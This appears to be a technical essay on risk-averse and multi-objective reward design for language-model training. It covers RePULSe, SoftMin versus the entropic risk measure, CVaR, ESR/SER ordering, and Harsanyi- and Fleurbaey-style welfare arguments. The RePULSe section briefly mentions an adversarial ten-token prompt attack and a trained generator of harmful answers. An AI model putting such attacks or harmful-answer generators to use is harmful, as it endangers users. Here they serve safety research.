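A failure that occurs once in a million answers would occur about a thousand times in a billion conversations. A film-review run of Risk-Averse RLHF would probably never include it, because the run samples about 25,000 answers and so has roughly a 2.5% chance of containing one such failure. A full run of the risk-conditioned method samples about 2.6 million answers and would contain two or three on average. A developer would need about 4.6 million answers to have a 99% chance of seeing the failure at least once.

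Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* that the rarer a bad answer becomes during training, the less often training can correct it directly. Its probability may still fall because the model learns from similar answers, or because other answers become more likely, but this isn't guaranteed.

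Their method, RePULSe, adds a second language model that learns to write bad answers. If p is the probability that the main model gives an answer and r is the answer's reward, the second model tries to produce answers with probabilities proportional to

p × e^(−βr)

The target distribution favours low-reward answers that the main model might really give. Suppose the main model gives an answer with a reward of −5 once in a million times, and otherwise gives answers with a reward of 5. The bad answer makes up about 2% of the target distribution at β = 1 and 99.8% at β = 2.

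The second model only approximates this target, so the algorithm reweights its answers to correct for the difference. At each step, the main model learns from its own answers in the ordinary way and also becomes less likely to give the bad answers the second model has found. The second model keeps learning too, because the main model's likely failures change during training. Zhao and colleagues chose a training objective that pushes the second model to find many kinds of bad answer, since finding one kind repeatedly would leave the others uncorrected.

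In the first test of RePULSe, the probability of a bad answer could be calculated exactly. DistilGPT2, a very small model, completed the prompt "This man is a" with at most two tokens, and an answer counted as bad if it contained a word from a list mostly of swear words. Ordinary reinforcement learning cut the probability of a bad answer quickly, then made little further progress. RePULSe kept reducing it to a much lower level, with nearly the same average reward.

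The larger experiments used SmolLM (135 million parameters), with answers of up to 20 tokens, and Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters), with answers of up to 100. Both models trained on 20,000 prompts, some of them adversarial. An answer counted as bad if its reward fell below −5 for SmolLM or −7 for Llama, near the bottom of the usual range. The baselines were PPO, a simpler algorithm called REINFORCE, versions of REINFORCE with extra penalties for low rewards, and a version of RePULSe that took bad answers only from the main model's own samples, which is the closest of these to Risk-Averse RLHF. Every method was limited to the same total number of sampled answers. RePULSe needs two sets of answers per step, so it made half as many updates to the main model.

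Even so, RePULSe gave a better trade-off between average reward and the frequency of bad answers, most clearly for SmolLM, where bad answers were already infrequent. Models trained with it also seemed to resist an automated attack that adds ten tokens to a prompt to provoke a bad answer, though this test covered only ten prompts per model.

These results don't show that the method reduces one-in-a-million failures. The researchers tested each trained Llama model on 2,500 new prompts, with four answers per prompt. Even if none of those 10,000 answers were bad, the failure rate could still be three in 10,000. For SmolLM they tested 50,000 answers per trained model, but even the 500,000 answers from ten such models would include a one-in-a-million failure only about 40% of the time. Only the two-token experiment could measure much smaller probabilities, because it needed no sampling.

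RePULSe's advantage also depended on the baselines having little left to learn. With a weaker drift penalty, training took longer to converge, and baselines that went through the data four times did much better than RePULSe, which went through it twice. Zhao and colleagues think RePULSe would eventually do better there too, given enough computing power.

If the starting model is well behaved, the second model may also find too few bad answers to start learning from. It searches only for bad answers to the prompts it receives, so someone else must find the unusual prompts. And if it succeeds with a capable system, the developer will have a model that specialises in harmful answers, which would be dangerous if anyone stole or leaked it.

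## Are the two penalties the same mathematics, and when do they disagree?

RVPO applies SoftMin to the objectives within one answer. SoftMin is the same function as the entropic risk measure, which financiers apply to uncertain outcomes. But swapping one penalty for the other can reverse the ranking of two policies.

### One formula, two lotteries

Take an answer with standardised scores of 1 for accuracy, 1 for completeness and −2 for safety. Suppose somebody draws one of the three objectives at random, with equal chances, and reads off its score. That score is 1 with probability 2/3 and −2 with probability 1/3. Its entropic risk measure, with coefficient k, is

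−(1/k) ln E[e^(−kX)] = −(1/k) ln[(e^(−k) + e^(−k) + e^(2k)) / 3]

The right-hand side is the answer's SoftMin. The same holds for any number M of objectives, because an expectation over M equally likely draws is the average of M terms.

The two lotteries differ, though. A language model samples one answer out of many, so each user gets a single row of the score table. No objective is sampled, and the patient has to live with both the accuracy and the safety of the answer. A policy can also raise its entropic score by making bad answers rarer, but it can raise SoftMin only by raising the scores, because the designer fixed safety's weight at one third.

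A disaster can be rare enough to have little effect on the entropic measure, but a very low score on one objective has a large effect on SoftMin unless there are a great many objectives. SoftMin is at most (ln M)/k above the lowest score, or 1.1/k for three objectives. The entropic measure can be as much as ln(1/p)/λ above the worst outcome, where p is the probability of that outcome, or 13.8/λ for a one-in-a-million disaster. The Erratic policy, which scores 10 except for a 2% chance of −90, had an entropic value of −50.9 at λ = 0.1. If its disaster happened once in a million answers, the value would be 9.8, close to the plain average.

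*Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization* (Li, Beirami and colleagues, 2020) applies the same formula to a model's errors on single training examples or on groups of examples. *Generalization In Multi-Objective Machine Learning* (2022) treats the group version as a family of ways to combine objectives. The energy-storage planner in *InFlow* (2026) uses the formula twice, once over its possible actions and once over the uncertain changes in its surroundings.

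### Two adversaries

CVaR has an interpretation in which an adversary changes the probabilities of the outcomes, up to a fixed factor. The entropic measure has a similar one, in which the adversary may change them as much as it likes but pays for doing so:

−(1/λ) ln E[e^(−λX)] = min over Q of { E_Q[X] + (1/λ) KL(Q‖P) }

P stands for the original probabilities and Q for the adversary's. KL(Q‖P) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of q ln(q/p) over all possible results. It is zero when Q equals P and grows as Q moves away from P. *Unifying Entropy Regularization in Optimal Control* (2025) describes this kind of formula as linking attitudes to risk with penalties for leaving a reference distribution.

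The adversary's best choice is to multiply each probability by e^(−λx), where x is the score, and rescale so the probabilities sum to 1. *A note on robust convex risk measures* (2024) gives this reweighting for random outcomes. Applying it to objectives gives the weights w_j, which set how much each objective counts in RVPO's training.

| | The answer (1, 1, −2), k = 1 | Erratic, λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
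| Original share of the worst item | 33% | 2% |
| Share after the adversary's change | 91% | 5.3% |
| Average score under the new shares | −1.73 | 4.74 |
| Adversary's payment | 0.73 | 1.88 |
| Total | −1.00 | 6.62 |

The penalty across outcomes protects a designer against errors in the probabilities, while the penalty across objectives protects against errors in the weights, such as giving safety a third of the weight when it deserved most of it.

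*InFlow* points out that a fixed coefficient penalizes the adversary's divergence but doesn't cap it. The adversary gains nothing by diverging when an answer scores 1 on everything, but it can gain a lot when the scores are very uneven. A designer who prefers a firm limit r on the divergence can still use the formula as a guide, because the worst average within that limit is at least the entropic value minus r/λ.

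### Splitting the variance

The disagreement between the two penalties is easiest to see in the variances. Pick a cell of the score table at random, by drawing first an outcome and then an objective. The variance of the score in that cell splits exactly in two:

total variance = average variance within rows + variance of the row means

The headache replies at the start have marks of (9, 3) and (2, 6). The variances within the rows are 9 and 4, which average 6.5. The row means are 6 and 4, which have a variance of 1. The total variance is 7.5, so nearly all of the spread is across objectives.

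In the coin example, the Alternating policy scores (10, 0) or (0, 10), and All-or-nothing scores (10, 10) or (0, 0). Both have a total variance of 25, which comes entirely from differences between objectives within each outcome for Alternating, and entirely from differences in the average score between outcomes for All-or-nothing.

Covariance accounts for the difference. It measures how far two scores move together, as the average product of their distances from their own means. If accuracy and safety have variances V₁ and V₂, equal averages and covariance C, then

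average variance within rows = (V₁ + V₂ − 2C) / 4

variance of the row means = (V₁ + V₂ + 2C) / 4

The covariance has opposite signs in the two formulas. The next table adds a policy that tosses one coin for accuracy and another for safety.

| Policy | Covariance | Average variance within rows | Variance of row means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating | −25 | 25 | 0 |
| Two separate coins | 0 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
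| All-or-nothing | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Steady, always (4, 4) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The total variance depends only on how often each objective takes each score. If a developer keeps those frequencies fixed, reducing one kind of variance increases the other by the same amount. To reduce both, the developer has to make accuracy or safety itself more reliable, as in Steady.

### Failing together or failing apart

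SoftMin ranks these policies the same way as the variance within rows, although it isn't a variance. The reason is a general property called supermodularity, which means that an increase in one score is worth more when the other scores are higher. At k = 1, for example, raising an answer's safety from 0 to 10 adds only 0.69 to its SoftMin if accuracy is 0, but 9.31 if accuracy is 10. The minimum is also supermodular.

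Meyer and Strulovici (2011), in *Increasing Interdependence of Multivariate Distributions*, compare random quantities whose separate distributions are fixed, so only the dependence between them can vary. With two quantities, every supermodular function has a higher expected value when the quantities are more likely to be low together, whatever cutoffs define "low". Because the separate distributions are fixed, the quantities are then also more likely to be high together. Puccetti and Wang (2015), in *Extremal Dependence Concepts*, trace the extreme case, in which the quantities always rise and fall together, to work by Hardy, Littlewood and Pólya in 1934.

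If a model is inaccurate in a tenth of its answers and unsafe in a tenth, expected SoftMin is highest when these are the same answers, while CVaR of the mean is lowest. *Value-at-Risk, Tail Value-at-Risk and upper tail transform* (2025) gives the CVaR result for financial losses, where the tail of a sum is worst when its parts move together. Under All-or-nothing, the worst half of outcomes for accuracy is also the worst half for safety, so neither objective can make up for the other.

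Meyer explains in *Interdependence in Multivariate Distributions* that the expected value of a sum of separate functions, one per objective, depends only on each objective's own distribution. How the objectives vary together therefore doesn't affect it, which is why MORE's sum of bent scores gave Alternating and All-or-nothing the same value.

With more than two objectives, the two penalties are less symmetrical. Suppose there are three pass-or-fail criteria and a model fails each one in a third of its answers. If the failures always coincide, a third of the answers fail everything and the rest are perfect, so the expected minimum is 2/3 and the CVaR of the mean at α = 1/3 is 0. If every answer instead fails exactly one criterion, the expected minimum is 0 and the CVaR is 2/3. This second pattern is possible only because the three failure rates add up to 1. Meyer and Strulovici note that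 perfect positive dependence is always clear, but that in general there is no obvious definition of perfect negative dependence among three or more quantities. For a medical rubric with up to 17 criteria, it is therefore clear which pattern of failures SoftMin ranks highest, but finding the best pattern for CVaR of the mean may take some calculation.

Whether a developer should want failures to coincide depends on whether the objectives need each other or can substitute for each other. A well-written letter of advice is useless if it cites the wrong law, so once the law is wrong, the developer loses little if the English is bad too. But a wrong dose does less harm if the answer also tells the patient to check with a pharmacist, so the developer would much rather that a wrong dose and a missing warning did not occur in the same answer. The economic applications that Meyer and Strulovici list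 divide in a similar way. Colleagues who dislike unequal pay have a reason to want their bonuses to rise and fall together, but a financial system is in more danger when its banks fail together. A rubric that takes a soft minimum over a safeguard and the thing it guards favors failures that coincide, which is the opposite of what the developer wants.

### Using both penalties at once

A designer can apply a penalty at each level. Suppose SoftMin with coefficient k reduces each row to a number, and the entropic measure with coefficient λ then combines the rows. If k = λ, the exponential in the second step undoes the logarithm in the first, leaving

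−(1/k) ln(average of e^(−k × score) over every cell of the table)

The formula no longer depends on how the cells are grouped into rows. Alternating and All-or-nothing tie because each contains two tens and two zeros. Li and colleagues prove the corresponding result for groups of training examples, where equal coefficients at both levels give the same value as pooling all the examples.

According to *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), Kupper and Schachermayer showed in 2009 that, apart from the plain average, the entropic measure is the only one that depends purely on the distribution, meets a technical condition called relevance, and gives the same value whether calculated in stages or all at once. CVaR gives two different values for the headache replies. With α = 0.5 at both levels, the staged calculation takes the lower mark in each row, 3 and 2, and then the lower of those,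 2. Pooling the four marks and averaging the lowest two gives 2.5.

The coefficient k penalizes only Alternating, which varies only within rows, and λ penalizes only All-or-nothing, which varies only between rows. The two options tie when the coefficients are equal. Otherwise, the option penalized by the larger coefficient ranks lower.

| Combined rule | Alternating | All-or-nothing | Steady |
|---|---|---|---|
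| k = 1, λ = 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 4 |
| k = 1, λ = 0.1 | 0.69 | 3.80 | 4 |
| k = 0.1, λ = 1 | 3.80 | 0.69 | 4 |
| CVaR of the minimum, α = 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Steady ranks first in every row, and under the entropic rules it ranks first whenever both coefficients are above about 0.082. The last rule, which takes the minimum within each answer and then averages the worst half of those minimums, also picks Steady. A designer who dislikes both kinds of spread would want this result.

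However, CVaR of the minimum can favor failures that coincide over failures that occur separately. Suppose accuracy and safety are each 0 in 5% of answers and 10 otherwise. If the failures always coincide, 5% of answers have a minimum of 0. If they never coincide, 10% do. At α = 0.1, CVaR is 5 when they coincide and 0 when they don't. At α = 0.05, it is 0 in both cases. It doesn't rank separate failures higher at any α, because fewer answers contain a failure when the failures overlap. A designer whose objectives are backups for each other would have to combine them in some way other than the minimum before applying CVaR.

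The levels can also serve unrelated purposes. Li and colleagues used two-level tilting on data with both scarce classes and noisy labels, and it significantly outperformed the methods they compared it with. A negative coefficient gives more weight to the best scores, which helps when the worst ones are probably mistakes. A developer with an unreliable judge might use this, though it would also hide real failures.

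### When a variance penalty rejects an improvement

For small differences, SoftMin is close to the mean minus k/2 times the variance, but subtracting the variance directly can rank an answer lower for scoring higher on one objective. With a coefficient of 1, an answer that scores (0, 0) gets a total of 0. An answer that scores (0, 10) has a mean of 5 and a variance of 25, for a total of −20, even though it is at least as good on both objectives.

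The problem starts well before a score reaches 10. If β is the coefficient on the variance, raising a score lowers the total once that score is more than 1/(2β) above the row's mean. RVPO-explicit, the version of RVPO that subtracts the variance, used β = 1 on standardised scores in its medical experiments, so the limit was half a standard deviation. An answer with scores of (1, 1, −2) exceeds that limit on accuracy and completeness, so making it slightly less accurate would raise its total. With SoftMin, raising a score always raises the total because all the weights are positive. It gives (0, 10) a score of 0.69 at k = 1, so the large improvement still earns a small reward.

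It isn't clear how much this matters in practice. In Montero and colleagues' tool-calling experiments with a 3-billion-parameter model, RVPO-explicit averaged 81.4% on the benchmark and ordinary RVPO 80.4%. Those experiments used only two rewards, so the scores within an answer may rarely have differed enough to do damage. In the medical runs with a model of the same size, where each answer had at least five scores, RVPO-explicit finished far behind, but those runs don't isolate the cause.

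The same fault appears across outcomes, as an example from finance shows. *Dynamically optimal portfolios for monotone mean–variance preferences* (Černý, Ruf and Schweizer, 2025) compares two investments with three equally likely results. The first returns −0.3, 0.6 or 1.2. The second returns −0.3, 0.6 or 2.4, so it is never worse and sometimes twice as good. Investors often judge such bets by the Sharpe ratio, the mean divided by the standard deviation. The ratio is 0.81 for the first investment and 0.80 for the second. An investor could raise the second investment's ratio to 0.82 by giving away 0.9 whenever it paid 2.4.

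Černý and colleagues base the repair on this trick. Their measure lets the investor discard part of any result before the mean and variance are computed, and takes the highest value this can achieve. A designer could do the same across objectives. With β = 1, the best use of (0, 10) is to count the 10 as a 1, which gives a mean of 0.5, a variance of 0.25 and a total of 0.25. The total for (0, 0) is 0, so the improvement now raises the total. The repaired penalty in effect ignores the part of a good score that would only add to the variance, much as return capping ignores reward above the cap.

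### Whether to handle risk or aggregation first

Every rule for scoring a table has to go through the outcomes and the objectives in some order. The simplest case is the choice between expected scalarised return (ESR) and scalarised expected return (SER). If G is the list of scores from one run of a policy and u is the function that aggregates them, then

ESR = E[u(G)]  and  SER = u(E[G])

ESR and SER are equal if u is a weighted sum. If u is concave, as SoftMin and the minimum are, ESR is never higher than SER, and the gap is the utility lost to variation between runs.

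In their work on tree search, Hayes and colleagues call the ESR approach naturally risk-aware, but that doesn't make it cautious. *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which u is the sum of the squares of two scores. One lottery yields (4, 3) or (2, 3) with equal probability. The other yields (1, 3) with probability 0.9 and (10, 2) with probability 0.1.

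| | SER | ESR |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) or (2, 3) | 18 | 19 |
| (1, 3) or, rarely, (10, 2) | 12.02 | 19.4 |

ESR picks the long shot because it squares each result before averaging, and squaring rewards extreme scores. It therefore reflects whatever attitude to risk the designer has built into u, whereas SER averages away the variation before applying u.

Their other example is a power plant under pollution rules. SER fits if the law limits emissions over a year, because a clean day can make up for a dirty one, but ESR fits if the plant pays a fine for every day above the limit.

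#### A case for SER

Caution about single runs is sometimes a mistake. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, 2020) describes a trader who must fly to another planet and back. On each leg, the indirect route is slow but always succeeds, the direct route succeeds 90% of the time, and a teleporter is instant but succeeds only 85% of the time. The user wants to minimize average travel time while keeping the chance of completing the whole trip above 88%.

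The best fixed plan under SER is to fly out by the direct route and back by the indirect one, which succeeds 90% of the time and takes 14.5 time units on average. An agent that followed ESR would try to meet the target on every trip. Since one trip either succeeds or fails, it would have to take the indirect route both ways, which takes 22 units. The user had already accepted some failures, so the extra time adds reliability they didn't ask for.

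SER also has drawbacks here. A common type of learning agent considers only what can still happen when it picks each action, so it chooses the direct route home, whose 90% success rate is above the 88% target. To stay above 88% overall, it must then fly out by the indirect route, and this plan takes 19.9 units for the same 90%. SER also favours mixing very different plans. An agent that teleports out and flies back indirectly on 65% of trips, and takes the indirect route both ways on the rest, succeeds about 90% of the time and takes only 13.2 units. Vamplew and colleagues say that people may prefer a more consistent plan, and SER cannot account for that preference.

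#### Risk measures in place of averages

ESR and SER both use the plain average across outcomes. *Scalarisation-based risk concepts for robust multi-objective optimisation* (Tu, Kantas and colleagues, 2024) examines the same choice of order for any risk measure. A designer can give each objective a risk-adjusted score and then combine the scores, or combine the objectives within each outcome and then apply the risk measure.

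In the coin example, with CVaR at α = 0.5 and the mean as the aggregation, aggregating first gives 5 for Alternating, 0 for All-or-nothing and 4 for Steady. Applying CVaR to each objective first gives 0, 0 and 4, because accuracy and safety each have a CVaR of 0 under both coin-flipping policies. The order therefore changes the highest-scoring policy from Alternating to Steady. Reducing each objective to a separate number first discards the information about which failures coincided.

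Tu and colleagues recommend handling risk first when a policy will run many times and only its combined performance matters, and aggregating first when each run has to be good in itself. Their advice extends earlier work on SER and ESR. They add that handling risk first has a practical advantage, because people can look at risk-adjusted accuracy and risk-adjusted safety and debate the trade-off. Aggregating first requires a formula for the trade-off before anyone can say what counts as a bad outcome.

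In four cases they find that the order makes no difference:

- The designer takes plain averages over outcomes and a weighted sum over objectives.
- The designer takes the worst case over outcomes and a weighted minimum over objectives, since the lowest number in a table is the same whichever way one searches for it.
- The designer looks only at the best outcome, whatever the aggregation.
- The designer uses value at risk with a weighted minimum, and defines value at risk jointly for all objectives, as the combinations of scores that the policy reaches on every objective at once with a given probability.

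The last case works because the minimum score is above a given threshold exactly when every score is. Using the entropic measure with the same coefficient across objectives and across outcomes adds a fifth case, because it pools all the cells the same way in either order.

### Three workers and a toxic task

In *It's a matter of timescale*, Mertens and colleagues built an example in which the order of averaging appears to determine who gets hurt. A company has three workers, with skill levels of 0.75, 0.6 and 0.2, and three daily tasks, with toxicities of 70, 25 and 10. A worker's daily dose is the task's toxicity times one minus the worker's skill, plus random noise. On the most toxic task, the most skilled worker therefore takes in about 17.5 units a day and the least skilled about 56.

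Each worker is an objective. An S-shaped curve turns a dose into a utility that is close to 1 well below a limit, one half at the limit and close to 0 well above it. The limit is 25 for a day and 400 for a month of 30 days. The total utility is the sum over the three workers. Mertens and colleagues trained an agent for each criterion, with three random seeds each:

- Under ESR, which applies the monthly curve to each month's doses, the agent rotated the workers so that all three ended up near 400. They sometimes exceeded the daily limit.
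- Under SER, which applies the curve to the average month, it rotated the two more skilled workers to keep them below the limit and sacrificed the third.
- When the daily curve applied to each day separately, the agent rarely switched the workers and kept them on the tasks that suited their skills.
- When the agent maximised the product of all three utilities, it put the least skilled worker on the worst task even more often than under SER.

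Mertens and colleagues conclude that the problem is too hard for three workers and that the employer needs more staff or better protection. No schedule can keep all three workers below 400 units a month, because even a perfectly fair rotation gives each of them about 406.

It gives less support to the idea that the order of averaging caused the sacrifice. Leaving out the noise, three simple schedules give these monthly results:

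| Schedule | Monthly doses, most to least skilled | Sum of utilities | Lowest utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair rotation | 406, 406, 406 | 1.40 | 0.47 |
| Tasks matched to skill | 525, 300, 240 | 1.92 | 0.08 |
| Least skilled always on the worst task | 188, 120, 1,680 | 1.98 | 0.00 |

The noise in a month's total is small, so ESR and SER give nearly the same values, and the sacrifice scores higher than the fair rotation under both. The agent trained under ESR seems to have found a kinder schedule than the one that scores best under ESR. The two criteria were used with different learning algorithms, which may explain the difference better than the criteria do. The product of the three utilities is also higher for matching tasks to skill (about 10.9) than for always sacrificing the same worker (about 7.9), so the agent that sacrifices one worker may not have found its best schedule either.

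Sacrificing one worker raises the total utility because the total is a sum across workers and the utility curve is flat far above the limit. Once a worker is far over 400, further exposure barely lowers the sum, and the other two workers gain. Multiplying the daily, monthly and long-run totals doesn't prevent this, since each total is still a sum across workers. Using the lowest utility among the workers instead would rank the fair rotation first under both ESR and SER.

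## Is it consistent to be averse to either kind of spread?

Adding up the workers' utilities led to sacrificing one of them. Yet Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, made a well-known argument that a consistent decision-maker has to add utilities up. His argument was about societies of people, but it applies to objectives too. If its premises hold, the expected minimum and CVaR of the mean both give the wrong answer in the coin example.

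### Harsanyi's theorem

Suppose that every person ranks gambles by expected utility, and that an overall ranking, say a government's, does the same. Suppose also that whenever every person is indifferent between two gambles, the overall ranking is indifferent too. Then the overall utility u must have the form that Mongin (1994) gives,

u = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + b

where u₁, u₂ and so on are the people's utilities and the other letters are fixed numbers. These premises allow zero or negative weights. To get positive ones, the overall ranking must also favour any gamble that is better for somebody and worse for nobody.

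Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give an intuitive proof. Take a society of two people, Ann and Bob, and measure each person's utility from 0 for the worst result to 1 for the best. Let W(a, b) be the overall utility when Ann gets a and Bob gets b, with W(0, 0) = 0. Now compare two coin flips:

- Heads gives (a, b) and tails gives (0, 0).
- Heads gives (a, 0) and tails gives (0, b).

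Under both, Ann has an even chance of a or 0, and Bob has an even chance of b or 0. Both people are therefore indifferent, so the overall ranking must be as well. Because it goes by expected utility,

½W(a, b) + ½W(0, 0) = ½W(a, 0) + ½W(0, b)

and so W(a, b) = W(a, 0) + W(0, b). By the definition of Ann's scale, she is indifferent between getting a for certain and getting 1 with probability a and 0 otherwise. Bob is unaffected by that choice, so W(a, 0) = a × W(1, 0). The same reasoning for Bob gives

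W(a, b) = a × W(1, 0) + b × W(0, 1)

which is a weighted sum.

If we replace people with objectives and set a equal to b, the two coin flips become All-or-nothing and Alternating. Harsanyi's premises require indifference between them. The premises also rule out aversion to uneven utilities, because (9, 3) is as good as (6, 6) when the objectives have equal weights.

Each cautious rule breaks at least one premise. If each objective's utility is simply its score, the pattern is:

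| Rule | Overall ranking follows expected utility | Respects unanimous indifference |
|---|---|---|
| Expected minimum | Yes | No |
| Expected square root of the mean | Yes | No |
| CVaR of the mean | No | No |
| Minimum of the average scores | No | Yes |

CVaR violates the independence axiom of expected utility theory. Under this axiom, if one gamble is better than another, it should stay better when both are mixed with the same chance of some third result. In the earlier example of time inconsistency, the CVaR agent preferred a certain 2 to a coin flip between 0 and 6, but preferred the flip when each option had a 50% chance of being replaced by 10.

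Violating a premise isn't inconsistent in itself, and unanimous indifference is easier to give up for objectives than for people. When each objective is worth little without the other, a designer has good reason to prefer All-or-nothing and can do so while maximising expected utility.

### Marks are not utilities

The theorem is about utilities, but a doctor's marks are measurements. A rise in safety from 3 to 6 may be worth more than a rise from 6 to 9. Suppose that a concave function, the square root, converts each objective's mark into its utility. Then (9, 1) is worth 3 + 1 = 4 and (5, 5) is worth about 4.47. The designer prefers the even marks while only adding up utilities, as Harsanyi requires.

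However, Harsanyi's utilities describe attitudes to gambles, so the same curve must also set the designer's attitude to risk. With square roots, a coin flip between a safety mark of 9 and one of 1 is worth the same as a certain 4. So the designer can't choose how cautious to be about each kind of spread separately. In the coin example, the expected sum of square roots is about 3.16 for both Alternating and All-or-nothing, and 4 for Steady. Harsanyi's premises allow a designer to reject both coin-flipping policies, but not to prefer one of them to the other.

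Sen and Weymark raised a related objection to Harsanyi's own use of the theorem, which is that the numbers it adds up represent people's rankings of gambles and may not measure well-being. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, replies that "well-being" probably didn't refer to one exact quantity before decision theory, so Harsanyi was entitled to supply one. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) defend the theorem differently. They start with a utilitarian sum for outcomes that are certain and assume it can be extended to gambles in a way that meets Harsanyi's conditions.

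The objection is harder to answer for AI scores. A reward model learns from choices between two answers, not between gambles, so its scores need not be utilities in Harsanyi's sense.

### Diamond's coin toss

In 1967 Diamond attacked the premise that the overall ranking should follow expected utility. Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, illustrates the objection with a prize worth 4 to either Ann or Bob. Giving it to Ann and tossing a coin for it both produce a total utility of 4, but Diamond thought the coin toss better because it gives both people a fair chance.

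No expected utility ranking of these results can agree with him. If such a ranking puts giving the prize to Ann level with giving it to Bob, it must also put a gamble between the two level with either.

The philosopher John Broome answers that the utilities are incomplete. If losing a fair draw is better for Bob than never having had a chance, his utility should be higher when he loses a draw than when Ann is chosen without one. Critics also ask why we shouldn't toss again after the coin picks Ann, since another toss would again give both people an equal chance. Epstein and Segal reply that a decision may depend on the past, so one fair toss is enough.

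This kind of fairness could matter when the scores belong to groups of users, as in MaxMin-RLHF. But it gives no reason to alternate between accurate but unsafe answers and safe but inaccurate ones, because accuracy and safety aren't owed a fair chance.

### Equality before and after chance

Someone who cares about equality can assess it in people's expected utilities, before the outcome is known, or in their final utilities, afterwards. If equality is measured by the lowest utility, the first approach gives the SER order and the second gives the ESR order. Fleurbaey criticizes the usual version of each approach.

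An evaluator who judges before chance resolves gives Alternating 5 and Steady 4. But whichever way the coin lands, the same evaluator will think (4, 4) would have been better than the actual (10, 0) or (0, 10). Fleurbaey's example is a climate change that helps the far north and south and harms the tropics in one scenario, and does the reverse in the other. If nobody's expected well-being falls, the change counts as harmless under this approach, even though both scenarios end badly.

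The usual way to judge afterwards is to apply a concave function φ to each person's utility, add up the results and take the expectation. This can override people's preferences even when there is no inequality. Suppose the two scores are Ann's and Bob's utilities. They always end up equal, and both would choose All-or-nothing over Steady because it gives each of them 5 on average instead of 4. With the square root as φ, this method still ranks Steady higher.

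Fleurbaey proposes finding, for each outcome, the equal score that would be just as good as the actual uneven ones. The evaluator then averages these equal scores over outcomes. For n people, one version is

E[ φ⁻¹( (φ(u₁) + … + φ(uₙ)) / n ) ]

where φ⁻¹ undoes φ. Fleurbaey proves that any continuous ranking must average equal scores of this general kind if it meets three conditions:

- If one option is at least as good as another however chance resolves, it is at least as good overall.
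- If everyone always ends up equal, the option with the higher expected utility is better.
- If there is no risk, an option that is better for everyone is better overall.

If φ(u) = −e^(−ku), the expression inside the expectation is SoftMin. Expected SoftMin, RVPO's objective, therefore belongs to Fleurbaey's class, as does the expected minimum. RVPO's indifference to the risk in All-or-nothing follows from Fleurbaey's second condition, but this justifies the indifference only if the scores are already utilities. If they are raw marks, the designer may have good reason to want some risk aversion as well.

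#### The cost of judging everyone together

Under Fleurbaey's rules, whether Ann should take a risk can depend on Bob's utility even if the risk doesn't affect him. Say Ann can keep 2 or flip a coin for 4 or 0. If Bob has 2 for certain, the flip lowers the expected minimum utility from 2 to 1. If Bob has 5, the expected minimum is 2 either way. Fleurbaey gives a more awkward case, in which the well-being of people long dead could affect which risks the living should take.

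A natural repair is to judge a risk by the expected utility of those who share it, provided that nobody else is affected. Fleurbaey shows that this clashes with even a mild aversion to inequality. Here is his example with numbers filled in:

| Option | Heads (Ann, Bob) | Tails (Ann, Bob) |
|---|---|---|
| No risk | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |
| Ann alone takes a risk | (4.1, 2) | (0.1, 2) |
| Both share a risk | (2.9, 2.9) | (0.9, 0.9) |

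Ann's risk is better than no risk, because her average is 2.1 and Bob is unaffected. No risk is better than the shared risk, which averages only 1.9. So Ann's risk must be better than the shared risk. But whether the coin lands heads or tails, the shared risk gives up only 0.3 in total to make Ann and Bob equal, and many people would accept that trade. With the repair added, Fleurbaey's conditions lead back to a weighted sum of expected utilities.

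This dependence on Bob seems odd for people but quite reasonable for objectives that need each other.

#### Combining the two judgements

Ben-Porath, Gilboa and Schmeidler (1997), in *On the Measurement of Inequality under Uncertainty*, argue for considering equality both before and after chance resolves. Gajdos and Maurin (2004), in *Unequal Uncertainties and Uncertain Inequalities*, present their case with three policies. Two of these are Alternating and All-or-nothing on a smaller scale, and the third always gives everything to the same person. With scores of 10 and 0, and the minimum as the measure, the results are:

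| Policy | Minimum of the averages | Expected minimum | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Alternating | 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Always (10, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The minimum of the averages gives the first two policies the same score, and the expected minimum gives the last two the same score. Only the combination gives all three different scores. Ben-Porath and colleagues combine Gini indices, a common measure of income inequality, in the same way. Gajdos and Maurin prove that, under a few conditions they consider reasonable, an evaluation must lie strictly between the two judgements wherever these differ. Fleurbaey objects that such a mixture has the drawbacks of both.

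### Sharing risk and avoiding catastrophe

Public safety raises the same issue with lives at stake. Keeney (1980) proved in *Equity and Public Risk* that a preference for balancing risks fairly between people conflicts with an aversion to catastrophes. As Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017) point out in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, equity here means that before the outcome is known, everyone has the same chance of dying, not that everyone meets the same fate.

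A case with two people shows why the conflict arises. Suppose Ann will certainly die and Bob is safe, or each of them independently has a 50% chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is 1 either way. Equity favours the second option, but it carries a 25% chance that both die. If u(d) is the utility of d deaths, choosing the second option requires

¼u(0) + ½u(1) + ¼u(2) > u(1)

which simplifies to u(0) + u(2) > 2u(1). Someone with this utility function would rather take an even gamble between no deaths and two than accept one death for certain. Someone averse to catastrophes would do the opposite.

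The conflict comes partly from the set-up. Because u depends only on the number of deaths, it gives the same value to one certain death whether the victim is known in advance or chosen by lot. If a coin decides whether Ann or Bob dies, their chances are equal and they never die together. Alternating between them has the same effect.

Keeney also assumed that the risks were independent. Bernard and colleagues start with two people who face independent risks of dying of 1/2 and 1/4, so both die with probability 1/8. If a policy evens the risks out to 3/8 each, the chance that both die can be anywhere from 0 to 3/8, depending on how the risks are related. If that chance stays at 1/8, the probabilities of zero, one and two deaths do not change. Bernard and colleagues prove that evening out the risks makes the distribution of deaths more catastrophic if the risks remain independent or become more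 positively correlated.

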